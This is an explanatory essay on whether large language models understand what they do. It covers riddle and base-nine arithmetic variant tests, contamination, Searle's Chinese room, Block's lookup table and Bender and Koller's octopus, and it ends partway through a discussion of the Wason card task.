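# Do large language models understand what they are doing? The tests of reasoning and the arguments on both sides

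## What understanding might mean, and what a test outside the training data is

A large language model is a neural network that has learned from an enormous body of text to predict how text continues. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. They explain, translate, write programs and solve hard problems, but researchers disagree about whether they understand any of it. Much of the evidence comes from tests that alter problems the models can solve. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. Changing the second "Friday" to "Monday" removes the trick. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) found that leading models solve most riddles of this sort but often still give a trick answer after a small change like this has removed the trick.

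A schoolchild who did that would seem to have learned the answer without understanding the question. Whether the same is true of a language model depends on what one means by understanding and on what was already in the model's training data.

### How a language model works

Developers build a language model in stages, beginning with pretraining. This stage starts with a neural network, a large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers (its weights). The network takes in a stretch of text, cut into words or fragments of words (tokens), and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) uses the example "The best pet is a", after which "dog" and "cat" should both get high probabilities. The training program then computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the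 probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of one half gives a penalty of about 0.7, and a probability of one in a hundred gives about 4.6. The program slightly adjusts the weights in the direction that would have lowered the penalty, and repeats this over terabytes of web pages and books. Any ability the network has with grammar or arithmetic comes from these adjustments, because nobody writes in the rules.

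After pretraining, a network can continue text but does not reliably answer questions. Developers therefore train it further, first on instructions paired with good responses and then on human judgements about which responses are better. Lin (2026) points out in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that this later training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge, rather than adding a detachable filter. The weights stay fixed once training ends. In use, the model produces one token, and the software adds it to the text and feeds the longer text back in to get the next token.

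A chain of thought is text that a model writes between the question and its answer. A cue as simple as "Let's think step by step" can prompt an ordinary model to write one, as Zhao, Tan and colleagues note in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025). A reasoning model writes one by default because its developers have trained it further, usually by rewarding correct answers to problems whose answers a program can check.

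The extra text lets the network do more computation. A single pass through the network has a fixed depth, so a problem that needs a long run of dependent steps may not fit into one pass, but later passes can build on the intermediate results the network has written. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, cite a proof about an idealised version of the transformer, the network design behind most current models. If this transformer can write t(n) tokens before answering a question of length n, it can carry out any computation that takes a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) t(n) steps. It is disputed whether a chain of thought describes what the network really computed. Fascendini and colleagues ran all their models with extended reasoning switched off, which affects how one should read their results.

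Some people think the way language models are trained shows that they don't understand. On this view, which Beckmann and Queloz call deflationary, a model that learned by predicting the next token has only tallied, on a vast scale, which words tend to follow which. Beckmann and Queloz reject the inference. The training objective determines what the network must achieve, but not how. For example, a pupil who has to supply the next line of a worked solution can remember the page or do the sum.

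### How the field divided

Until recently, AI researchers broadly agreed that their systems did not understand what they processed. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) gives the example of face-recognition software, which does not grasp that faces are parts of bodies. Large language models ended that agreement. One camp took the models' conversation and their scores on tests of reading and inference as signs of real if imperfect understanding. The other replied that word prediction teaches the form of language without its meaning, and that people readily see a mind behind fluent text, as users of the simple chatbot Eliza did in the 1960s. The paper also reports a 2022 survey that asked researchers in natural-language processing whether some model trained only on text could ever "understand natural language in some non-trivial sense",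 given enough data and computing power. Even on this modest claim, the 480 who answered were almost evenly split, with 51 percent agreeing and 49 percent disagreeing.

Their best case for caution concerns BERT, an early language model from Google. One test asked BERT to pick the statement that fitted an argument. For example, given the argument that someone who stole a car at 17 should not lose the vote for life as a felon, it had to choose between "Grand theft auto is a felony" and "Grand theft auto is not a felony". BERT scored close to humans. A research group then noticed that certain words in the statements, such as "not", helped to predict the right answer. When the group changed the items so that these words no longer helped, BERT did roughly as well as guessing. It had relied on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer without being what makes it right.

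Larger models can exploit subtler shortcuts that no human tester would spot, so Mitchell and Krakauer distrust high scores on such tests. But they also ask whether correlations on a large enough scale might do everything that understanding does, and whether it would then be right to call them shortcuts. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the field as "deeply divided", and in *Understanding large language models demands distinguishing human projection from machine cognition* (2026), Li, Teng and colleagues call the contest between "genuine understanding" and "pattern matching" an impasse.

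### Four things the word can mean

The two camps disagree partly because they often mean different things by "understanding." Some mean reference, the grasp of what words stand for. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad introduced the term "symbol-grounding problem" in 1990 for the difficulty of connecting words to things. *Agentic Large Language Models* retells his illustration, in which someone who knows no Chinese tries to learn it from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. At some point the symbols have to connect with something outside language. (John Searle's Chinese room is a related thought experiment.) *Language writ large* holds that models such as ChatGPT lack this connection completely, because no senses tie their words to things. A written test can show whether a model uses "north" or "tickle" correctly and consistently, but it cannot satisfy anyone who thinks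 reference requires sensory contact, because correct use doesn't show where the words got their meaning.

Others mean by understanding a grasp of how the parts of a subject depend on one another. Someone who understands an engine in this sense can say what would happen if a hose came loose. Behavioural tests are most useful for this kind of understanding, because it shows in answers to "what if" questions.

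Understanding can also mean knowing what one is doing and why. A clerk may apply a tax rule correctly for years without knowing what it is for. Lin makes a related distinction between competence at a task and agency, and would reserve words such as "belief" and "intention" for carefully specified functional roles. Researchers can partly test for this kind of understanding by comparing a model's account of its method with its behaviour, but to check the account fully they also need evidence from inside the network.

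Some people use "understanding" to mean conscious comprehension, the experience of something making sense. Written tests provide very little evidence of this, since a model trained on human descriptions of experience can produce more of them whether or not it has any experience itself. Even in people, the feeling of understanding is a poor guide to the ability. The entry *Understanding* (2021), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, cites the psychologist Frank Keil on how often people think they know what gives a helicopter its lift, or how pedals propel a bicycle, but are badly wrong.

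### Understanding as a grasp of dependence

Philosophers have written extensively about the dependence sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's standard example is a car mechanic who can make sense of an unfamiliar engine and anticipate how a change in one part will, or will not, affect the others. The mechanic's understanding can be pictured as a map of variables joined by arrows, where each arrow means that a change in one variable brings about a change in another. The philosopher Stephen Grimm argues that understanding requires more than accepting such a map as true, because one must also be able to set a variable to a new value and work out the consequences.

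Dellsén bases a definition on this idea in *Beyond Explanation*. A person understands a phenomenon if and only if they grasp a sufficiently accurate and comprehensive model of the dependence relations around it. ("Model" here means a representation, as in a scientific model, not a neural network.) The model must also include what does *not* depend on what. Understanding then comes in degrees, and context determines how much is enough to say that someone understands. Dellsén's account covers the understanding of phenomena, chiefly in natural science, and sets aside the understanding of sentences.

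The definition still helps with the cowboy riddle. "Friday is the horse's name" is the right answer only because three days after Friday is not Friday. A solver who understood that would stop giving this answer once the days no longer conflicted.

Not every philosopher accepts this account. Kareem Khalifa denies that understanding takes any special ability beyond those of ordinary scientific knowledge. Linda Zagzebski ties it to being able to give one's reasons, which would include knowing what one is doing, while Grimm allows that people can understand things they can't put into words. Linnemann and Michels (2026), in *Scientific understanding as dependency-grasping*, keep Dellsén's central idea but object that scientific understanding often includes an awareness of where one's model stops being reliable. This matters in practice for language models, which could trace many dependencies correctly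 and still give no sign of when they had gone beyond what they knew.

### What counts as off-distribution

If understanding shows in answers to "what if" questions, a test of it needs questions whose answers the model has not simply stored. An off-distribution test tries to ensure this by using items that differ systematically from the training data. For decades researchers used a weaker test, in which they shuffled a dataset, trained the model on one part and tested it on the rest. The test items were new but of exactly the same kind as the training items. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, describe how models matched human scores on many such tests by 2019 but then did worse when the kind of data changed.

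A tester can change a short story problem, such as one in which Ann has 15 apples and buys 26 more, in several ways. The tester can reword it or use an unusual layout while keeping everything that matters, or change the content by substituting other names, objects and numbers. Another option is to keep the question but change a rule behind it: in base nine, where the digits stop at 8, 15 + 26 is 42, not 41. The tester can also make the problem longer, perhaps with forty purchases in a row, or replace sums with a wholly new kind of task, such as a game whose rules the solver must work out during play.

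Hupkes and colleagues express such differences in probabilities. If x is the question and y the right answer, the chance of meeting the pair is

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x)

and a shift between training and test can affect either factor. New wording, new content and greater length change p(x), which questions turn up. A changed rule alters p(y | x), the right answer to the same question. (If the prompt announces the new rule, one could equally call the whole prompt a new question. The classification is a convenience.) Other authors cut the field differently. Hupkes and colleagues list six types of generalisation, among them the recombination of familiar parts and transfer between languages, and Zhao and colleagues sort shifts into task, length and format.

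Failure on a reworded problem is the strongest evidence against understanding, since nothing relevant has changed. Failure on a longer version of a problem is weaker evidence, because every extra step adds another chance of error.

### The accuracy gap and its control

The basic measure is a subtraction:

gap = accuracy on familiar items − accuracy on matched variants

A model that gets 95 percent of ordinary sums right and 60 percent of altered ones (invented figures) has a gap of 35 points. A small gap is a good sign only if the score on ordinary sums is high, since a score of 20 percent can drop by at most 20 points.

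A model may do worse on variants of a task simply because they are harder. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) tried to rule this out by keeping a task's procedure the same and changing the conditions it runs under, such as the use of base ten in arithmetic. Addition in base nine takes the same steps as in base ten, adding the digits and carrying when the total passes the limit. If the two versions are about equally hard, they argue, a drop in accuracy reflects habits fitted to the usual conditions. They also checked whether the model had missed the instruction by asking it which number comes after a given one. A model that answers 10 when asked what comes after 8 is at least following the instruction to work in base nine.

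People can serve as the control instead, in which case the measure is the model's gap minus the human gap. Fascendini and colleagues found an unusually clean case. Their human participants did better on the altered riddles than on the originals, while the models did worse, so difficulty alone can hardly explain the models' drop. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) also found that people did much better than models on altered versions of famous logic puzzles. Mitchell and Krakauer warn, however, that tests designed for people rest on assumptions about human cognition that may be false of a network, and what is easy for one need not be easy for the other.

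### What the model may already have met

Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in the training data. Nwadike and colleagues distinguish it from a milder problem, in which the data contain many examples of the same kind of task. A model trained on three school mathematics problems of some type may have to reason to solve a fourth, but for a model trained on ten thousand, the next one is routine. If the test item itself was in the data, the model can answer it from memory.

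Either way, the score on familiar items rises, which widens the gap between those items and the variants. If the variants were also in the training data, the score on them rises and hides a gap that should be there. Published tests always carry this risk, because anything online can end up in the next model's training text.

Outsiders can seldom check whether a test item was in a model's training data, because the companies behind the leading models do not publish their training text. Hupkes and colleagues complained in 2022 that this made it hard to tell whether even an invented word was new to a model. Even if the text were published, its volume would make checking difficult, because a search finds exact copies far more easily than paraphrases. Fascendini and colleagues checked indirectly by giving each model the first 40 percent of a riddle and seeing whether it reproduced the rest almost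 word for word. A model that can do so has almost certainly memorised the riddle, but one that cannot may still have been trained on it. So for a commercial model, "outside the training data" usually means "much rarer in it, as far as anyone can tell". Wu and colleagues acknowledge this and do not claim that base-nine sums were absent.

Researchers can be certain that a test is outside the training data if they create that data themselves. Zhao and colleagues trained models from scratch, with between 62,000 and three billion weights, to transform strings of letters using two operations: moving every letter 13 places along the alphabet, and rotating the whole string by one position. The models learned to apply two operations in a row and write out the intermediate step. They got everything right on pairings from their training. But when they had trained on three of the four possible pairings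 and were tested on the fourth, rotation followed by rotation, only 0.01 percent of their responses were fully correct, even though they had seen rotation in other pairings.

Zhao and colleagues also offer a theorem. Let Δ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the training and test distributions give to any set of items, and B the largest possible penalty on a single item. Then, with high probability,

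expected test penalty ≤ average training penalty + 2BΔ + a term that shrinks as the training sample grows

This inequality limits how badly a model can do but does not predict that it will do badly. When Δ exceeds one half, 2BΔ exceeds B, the maximum penalty, so the inequality allows any result. The case for brittleness therefore rests on the experiments, most directly those on small models in an artificial alphabet game. When Zhao and colleagues mixed in the missing kind of example at a proportion of about 0.00015, the models quickly learned it. This matters for contamination because, if large models behave at all similarly, a trace of a puzzle's variants in the training text could be enough for them to learn those variants.

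## Thought experiments: the Chinese room, the lookup table and the octopus

An off-distribution test is worth running only if a good answer to an unfamiliar question would be evidence of understanding. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block, and later the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, used imaginary cases to argue that good answers could never be enough to show understanding.

### The Chinese room

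In the late 1970s the Yale researcher Roger Schank and his colleagues wrote programs that answered questions about simple stories. Suppose that in one story a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. The story leaves out whether he ate it, but the program could answer that he did not, because it had a "script" of what normally happens in restaurants. Some AI researchers thought such a program literally understood the story. Searle argued against this view in *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980).

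Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with a large batch of Chinese writing. People outside pass in a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first by their shapes. A third batch comes with rules for which symbols to hand back. The people outside call the three batches a script, a story and questions, and the symbols he hands back answers, but he doesn't know this. In time, he gets so good at following the rules, and the programmers so good at writing them, that his answers look exactly like a native speaker's. He also answers questions in English about English stories. The two sets of answers seem equally good from outside, but he understands only the English.

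Searle's target was "strong AI", the view that running the right program is enough for understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sets out his case against it roughly like this:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese that gives an understanding of Chinese to anything that runs it.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
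3. So strong AI is false.

Searle thought that some machines can understand, since he regarded the brain as a machine that does. But he claimed that running a program is not what makes the brain understand. He meant this to hold for every program, so it should hold for a language model too. The man in the room would have a list of the network's weights instead of rules about symbols. He would follow instructions for multiplying and adding the weights, and would produce fluent Chinese without understanding any of it.

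The most common objection is the systems reply. It holds that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book, the stored symbols and the scratch paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and symbols and do all the work in his head. The system would then contain nothing that isn't in him, but he still wouldn't know that the story is about hamburgers.

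But this answer assumes that any understanding inside the man's head would have to be his. The philosopher David Cole, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, imagines asking the room in Chinese "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers would not describe Searle's height or breakfast. If anyone understands Chinese here, it is a second mind created by the running program, and Searle's ignorance is no evidence about that mind. Searle thought this begged the question. He wrote that a Chinese "subsystem" would know only that "squiggle squiggle" comes before "squoggle squoggle", and the only reason to credit it with more is that its output looks right.

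Searle is right that the systems reply gives no positive reason to think the system understands, but the reply can block his argument without one. An English speaker understands English even though no single neuron in their brain does. To get from "the man doesn't understand" to "nothing here understands", Searle needs the further claim that manipulating symbols by their shape can never produce meaning.

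Searle made that claim explicit in 1984. He argued that programs are purely formal, or syntactic, while minds have contents, or semantics, meaning that their thoughts are about things. Since syntax is not enough for semantics, he concluded, a program is not enough for a mind. David Chalmers replied with a parody in which recipes are syntactic, syntax is not enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not enough to make a cake. But following a recipe involves flour and an oven, and running a program likewise involves a physical machine with causes and effects of its own. Searle answered that the same program could run on water pipes, so whatever is special about one machine can't be what the program contributes. They disagree about whether a pattern of causes and effects, which brains, chips and pipes might all share, could be enough for a mind, and the Chinese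 room doesn't settle that question.

Supporters of the robot reply accept that a program shut in a room understands nothing. They propose to put the computer in a robot with a camera and limbs, so that it could learn what a hamburger is by seeing and handling one. Searle responded by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands out move the legs, but to him they are just more symbols. He also pointed out that supporters of this reply have given up the idea that manipulating symbols is enough for understanding. The philosopher Jerry Fodor agreed with that point but thought Searle had made a mistake. Fodor argued that symbols may mean something only when they have the right causal links to the world, and that the failure of links passing through a man with a rule book doesn't show that every other kind would fail.

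Other critics distrust the intuition that the argument starts from. A language model with a hundred billion weights needs roughly two hundred billion multiplications and additions for each token. If the man did these by hand, at one a second and without sleep, a single token would take him more than six thousand years. It is hard to see why anyone's intuition about such a process should count for much. Paul and Patricia Churchland compared Searle to someone who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light and concludes that light can't consist of electromagnetic waves.

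### The lookup table

Searle's argument is about programs in general. In 1981 Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, made a narrower one, about a single very stupid program. His target was the idea behind the Turing test, in which a machine passes if a judge who exchanges typed messages with it and with a person can't tell which is which. Block first repaired the idea so that it didn't depend on how gullible the judge was. In the repaired version, intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone might type. (He meant having thought or reason at all, rather than being clever.)

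A person can type only finitely many strings of sentences in an hour. Block imagined a large team picking out all the strings that read as conversations in which one party's contributions make sense, and storing them in a machine. To keep the personality consistent, the team might write the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. When the judge types sentence A, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the judge types C, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, B, C and types the fourth sentence of one of them. It can go on like this for an hour, whatever the judge types. Block concluded that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", and that any intelligence in its replies belongs to the people who wrote them.

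Could a language model be a machine like that? Suppose it has a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces and consider exchanges only 20 pieces long. The number of possible sequences is

50,000²⁰ = 5²⁰ × 10⁸⁰ ≈ 10⁹⁴

The observable universe contains around 10⁸⁰ atoms, so a table with one atom per sequence would need a hundred trillion universes.

Nearly all of these sequences are gibberish, but the table would still be impossibly large without them. Block cites an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words and supposes, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. A table of replies to single sentences might then fit in a large data centre. But every further sentence multiplies the number of strings by 10¹⁵, so six sentences give 10⁹⁰, and the hundred or so in an hour's conversation give 10¹⁵⁰⁰. A model with a trillion weights stores only 10¹² numbers. No machine built from atoms,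 including a language model, can hold an open-ended conversation by looking up each exchange in a table.

Block replied that his machine need only be logically possible, because he was attacking a definition of intelligence, and a definition fails if something conceivable could satisfy it without being the thing defined. He also speculated that the machine could exist if matter somewhere in the universe were infinitely divisible. He then considered changing the definition so that intelligence means responding sensibly without an explosion in the resources used. He replied that this change gives him what he wanted, because the new definition places a condition on what goes on inside the machine.

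The arithmetic does not refute the point that two systems could behave alike and differ in whether they think. Behaviour is therefore only evidence about the inner process. Block gives a more everyday example than the machine. Jones plays two chess grandmasters at once and seems to be a genius, but he is copying each one's moves against the other, so the intelligence behind his good moves is theirs. A language model that reproduces a memorised solution is in much the same position, which is why contamination matters so much.

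The arithmetic doesn't show that a model's process is a good one, either. Block suggested that a practical version of his machine might combine a fairly small store of conversations with a "bag of tricks", like the keyword rules that the chatbot Eliza used. BERT, which relied on words like "not", was closer to this than to a complete table. A model that isn't a complete table could still rely heavily on partial storage and shallow rules instead of real understanding, and it takes experiments to find out how much of its success comes from them. Some experiments vary the questions, and others look at what happens inside the network.

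Block did not try to say what the right kind of process would be, and wrote only that his machine lacked the necessary "richness". He thought that Martians with a psychology quite unlike ours could be intelligent. So someone who wants to use Block's argument against language models has to show that the models work in a way that rules out intelligence, not just that they work differently from people.

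### The octopus and the parrot

Bender and Koller were writing about language models from the start. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), where NLU stands for natural language understanding, they define meaning as a relation:

M ⊆ E × I

Here E is the set of expressions in a language, and I is the set of communicative intents, which are what speakers use expressions to convey. M contains the pairs (e, i) in which people can use e to convey i. Understanding means recovering i from e. Intents are about something other than language, such as a real window that the speaker wants open. Bender and Koller call expressions form. They argue that a system trained only on form cannot learn M, however much text it gets, because its training data contain only one half of every pair.

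Their illustration begins with two English speakers stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen anything on land, but it is very good at statistics, and eventually it can predict how one of the islanders will reply to the other. Then it cuts the cable and takes that islander's place. It handles small talk well. When the remaining islander describes a new invention, a coconut catapult, and asks for comments, the octopus sends "Cool idea, great job!", which had followed similar messages in the past. The islander is satisfied, but only because she herself reads meaning into the reply. Later, a bear attacks her, and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus can't help, because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are.

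Bender and Koller tried the bear question on GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, which produced "You're not going to get away with this!" As a forecast of what chatbots would be unable to say, the story was wrong, because today's chatbots give sensible advice on far stranger emergencies. Bender and Koller expected the octopus to fail because people keep saying new things, so an octopus that hadn't learned meaning would need to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies, like the entries in Block's table. This assumes that the only options are learning the meaning and storing the replies. Language models can't have stored the replies, so either they have learned something about meaning, or they produce good replies to new messages in a third way that Bender and Koller did not describe.

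Bender and Koller's official claim is harder to test than the story suggests, because it covers only systems trained purely to predict strings. They give the example of a model trained on all the Java programs on the code-sharing site GitHub and then asked what a program will output. They consider this test unfair because the training included code but not its execution, and they take the unfairness as proof that the training lacked something essential. Colleagues objected that the code on GitHub includes unit tests, short checks that state what a piece of code should return for a given input. Bender and Koller accepted that a learner able to recognise and interpret these tests would have "partial grounding". They also excluded from their claim models trained on questions paired with correct answers.

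These exemptions now apply to almost every model that people use, because of the training that follows pretraining. For a reasoning model, that training can include running the code it writes, which is close to what the imaginary Java model lacked. The argument that a model *cannot in principle* have learned meaning, because it has seen only form, therefore no longer applies to the systems in dispute. One can still doubt that such training teaches a model what "coconut" refers to.

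Its conclusion became famous in a different form through *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which Bender, the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru and two co-authors published in 2021. ("Stochastic" means governed by chance.) The paper is mostly about the environmental impact and financial cost of large models and the biases they absorb. Gebru lost her job at Google in a dispute over its publication. The paper describes a language model as a "stochastic parrot" that stitches together pieces of language according to how they tend to combine, "without any reference to meaning". The phrase spread both as a summary of the sceptical view and as an insult. The journalist Kelsey Piper has objected that it fits pretraining at best and ignores everything developers do to the model afterwards.

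### Do words need contact with things?

The octopus fails because it has never encountered a coconut. This is the symbol-grounding problem, which Stevan Harnad illustrated with the Chinese-only dictionary. There are several ways to answer it, the boldest of which is to deny that meaning depends on contact with the things words refer to.

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, point out that "perpetual motion machine" is meaningful although no such machine could exist. Even for ordinary objects, reference seems to contribute less to meaning than one would expect. If a country issued postage stamps that were made of clear glass, were larger than a house, or existed only in an online account, people would still recognise them as stamps, because a stamp is defined by its connection with paying, letters and delivery. On this view, known as conceptual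 role theory, a word gets most of its meaning from how its concept relates to other concepts.

Text might well reveal that network. People's concepts shaped what they wrote, so a learner can try to infer the concepts from the writing, much as one can work out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon. As evidence, Piantadosi and Hill cite experiments on colour. A model trained on text alone recovered much of how colours are arranged, such as which ones are similar, and language models needed only a few examples linking words to actual colours to line up their arrangement with the real one. If that is typical, a few labelled objects might let the octopus work out what its other words refer to. Piantadosi and Hill compare it to people who knew about water before anyone had discovered H₂O, who lacked part of the concept but still meant something by "water".

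Bender and Koller had already considered an answer along these lines. They argued that relations between expressions, however deep, are still relations within language, and that treating them as meaning leaves out what language is for. They granted that a network's internal representations capture similarities of meaning, but thought this only a weak reflection of meaning itself. If systems trained on unpaired texts in two languages learned to translate as well as those trained on translations, that would seem to refute them, but they suggested the lesson might be that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. They may be right about translation, but if every new success can be explained this way, no predictions follow from their position.

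*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) objects to conceptual role theory itself, noting that it works most naturally for logical words like "and", "not" and "some", which don't refer to anything. To know the meaning of "and" is to know that one may infer "A and B" from A together with B, and A from "A and B". It is much less obvious that such rules could give the whole meaning of "coconut". The paper also describes a concept's role as its role in an individual's reasoning or in guiding that individual's actions. On that definition, a record of how words are related is not enough for a conceptual role. A reasoner must also use those relations, and whether a language model is a reasoner is the question we started with. Piantadosi and Hill would probably agree, since they hold that neither a model's training data nor its architecture can show what it means by a word, and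 that one has to study how its internal states interact.

Another answer accepts that words need a connection to things but denies that each speaker has to make that connection. People today can refer to the mathematician Peano without having met him, because they belong to a community whose use of the name leads back to him. *Agentic Large Language Models* uses this example to explain Mandelkern and Linzen's view in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023). The words in a model's training text are more than shapes because they have histories that connect them to people and coconuts, and Mandelkern and Linzen argue that this may be enough for the model's words to refer as well.

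If they are right, the octopus's "coconut" could refer to coconuts after all, since it picked the word up from people who use it that way. But a speaker can refer to something in this way without knowing anything about it. Someone who overhears the name "Peano" on a bus can refer to Peano just by asking who he was. Inherited reference would make a model's sentences true or false of the world, but it would not show that the model understands them.

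The remaining answer is to give models contact with the world. Many current models train on images as well as text, and some control robots or software. Bender and Koller called training with photographs or with records of interaction "an exciting avenue of research" and agreed that models could learn meaning from it, to the extent that the data represent what speakers intend. Piantadosi and Hill also thought it would help, and reported that models trained on both images and text match human judgements about words better than models trained on text alone. But in 2022 they found that such models still fell short in simulating how their own actions would change their surroundings and in knowing the goals that lead people to speak. The two sides therefore nearly agree on this point. Searle would be unimpressed, because adding a camera feed is a version of the robot reply, which he rejected.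 Harnad partly agrees with him, since he holds that even a robot whose symbols were firmly connected to the world could lack the feeling of understanding.

### A full mind or no meaning at all

Philosophers have not moved closer to agreement as the models have improved. At one end, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever defend what they call the Whole Hog Thesis in a 2025 book. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) quotes their description of ChatGPT as "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent", on a par with humans, that can believe, want and wonder. At the other end, *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* denies that ChatGPT's sentences mean anything.

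Cappelen and Dever argue, in part, that people make sense of chatbots by crediting them with a whole set of attitudes and abilities at once. It is hard to explain why ChatGPT recommended a particular train without supposing that it knows the timetable and has understood what the user wants. They accept that taking these attributions at face value means removing assumptions about human beings from the philosophy of language and mind, and *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* agrees that traditional theories contain such assumptions.

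The islander in the octopus story also makes sense of her correspondent by attributing beliefs and desires to it, but Bender and Koller present this as her mistake. Whether such attributions are a guide to the truth depends on whether the behaviour has a better explanation that doesn't involve beliefs and desires. The story provides one by stipulating that the octopus repeats what followed similar messages, but nobody can stipulate how ChatGPT produces its replies. Ellie Pavlick, whose view *Agentic Large Language Models* also reports, concludes that the question is empirical and that researchers should study whether a model's representations have the structure that grounding is supposed to provide.

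### Which kind of understanding is at stake

The octopus argument is about reference and communicative intent. It leaves open whether a system could understand how the parts of a subject depend on one another. An octopus that had read enough about engines might work out what happens when a hose comes loose without knowing what a hose looks like.

Block's argument applies most directly to this grasp of how things depend on one another. His machine stores a separate entry for every conversation and doesn't represent how anything depends on anything else, so its correct answers to "what if" questions don't come from tracing consequences. The same reasoning applies to knowing what one is doing and why, since an explanation could also be a stored string. But Block's argument no longer counts against a system once there is good evidence that the system doesn't work by retrieval, and tests with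 new questions can provide some of that evidence.

Searle meant his argument to rule out understanding in every literal sense. He wrote that the computer had zero understanding, unlike his own partial understanding of German. But the man in the room most clearly lacks the experience of knowing what the words mean, and by 2010 Searle described his conclusion in terms of consciousness and intentionality (the property of being about something). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that his 1980 argument does not directly support a conclusion about consciousness. A reader could accept that a program has no conscious comprehension and still think that it grasps dependencies, or even that its words refer.

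Someone who fully accepts Searle's argument has no reason to treat test scores as evidence of understanding, because the story already assumes that the man's answers are perfect. If a tester changes the base of the arithmetic or invents a new game, the man still follows his rules and answers correctly without understanding. Critics reply that we judge other people by their behaviour too, so it is unfair to hold machines to a different standard. Searle thought this missed the point, because he was asking what we attribute to people when we say they understand, not how we know that they do. On his view, no test could tell whether a machine that used language as well as people in every situation understood it. Asking the machine would not help either. In 2024 ChatGPT said that it understood English words, and then agreed that Searle's argument applied to it.

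## From a failed test to a lack of understanding: the argument and its gaps

Most sceptics about language models don't share Searle's view that test results are beside the point. They think a test can reveal a lack of understanding, and they argue from failures roughly like this:

1. Whoever understands a task copes with changes that leave its principle intact.
2. The model does not cope with such changes.
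3. So the model does not understand the task.

In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) explain the appeal of this reasoning with the example of a student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on other instructors' tests. The tutor would suspect that the student had cheated, or had memorised questions the tutor kept reusing.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, but the first premise is too strong, because people who understand addition still sometimes get sums wrong. Grzankowski and colleagues therefore propose a weaker version, in which a failure only lowers our confidence that the model has the ability, because the ability no longer best explains the model's earlier successes. This version is more defensible, but it depends on how well we can rule out other explanations of the failure.

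### Knowing something and showing it

In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, what a system is able to do, from performance, what it does under particular conditions. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applies the distinction to machines and illustrates it with research on infants. Babies drop their favourite toys as if they didn't know that things fall. But when psychologists showed them puppet shows in which some objects rested on a surface and others floated in mid-air, they stared longer at the floating ones, as if surprised. Firestone interprets this to mean that the babies knew about gravity and dropped their toys because they had poor control of their hands.

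Language models have obstacles of their own, and the simplest is the form of the answer. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe two ways to test whether a model knows that "Every child has studied" is grammatical and "Every child have studied" is not. The first is to ask the model which sentence is better and have it reply "1" or "2". The second is to compare the probabilities it gives to the two sentences, which often gives better results. Judging sentences and reporting the judgement as a number is an extra task, and a model can fail at it while still tracking grammar. *Agentic Large Language Models* makes the same point about a test of whether a model can follow a person's mistaken belief. A model that can't answer in the required format may still give the right continuation a higher probability.

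A model can also fail a test because it runs out of computation. Millière and Rathkopf report an experiment with a network that can process a sentence internally for more or fewer rounds before it answers. In one test sentence, someone who makes lamps by putting glow sticks into jars needs bigger jars because something is too big. The network had to fill in what was too big. With the same weights, it favoured "jars" after a few rounds and the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more.

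Differences in instructions can also affect the results. In one comparison, people did better than models at matching verbs to distant subjects in sentences with several nested clauses. But the people had been given instructions, practice and feedback, while the models got only the sentences. When Andrew Lampinen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better, even on sentences more deeply nested than any the people had seen. *CogBattery* (2026), which compares 54 models with human data on psychological tasks, notes that models can fail a standard memory test because they have misunderstood the task.

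Any of these obstacles could make the second premise true while the conclusion is false. To use a failure as evidence, a tester has to show that the changed task didn't add a new demand.

### The card task

People fail tests of this kind too, and the best-studied example is a puzzle the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in the 1960s. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and people are asked which ones they must turn over to check the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is A and 7, since only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Turning over the 4 is useless because the rule allows any letter behind an even number. According to *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions*, only five of the first 128 students Wason tested got it right, while 46 percent chose A and 4.

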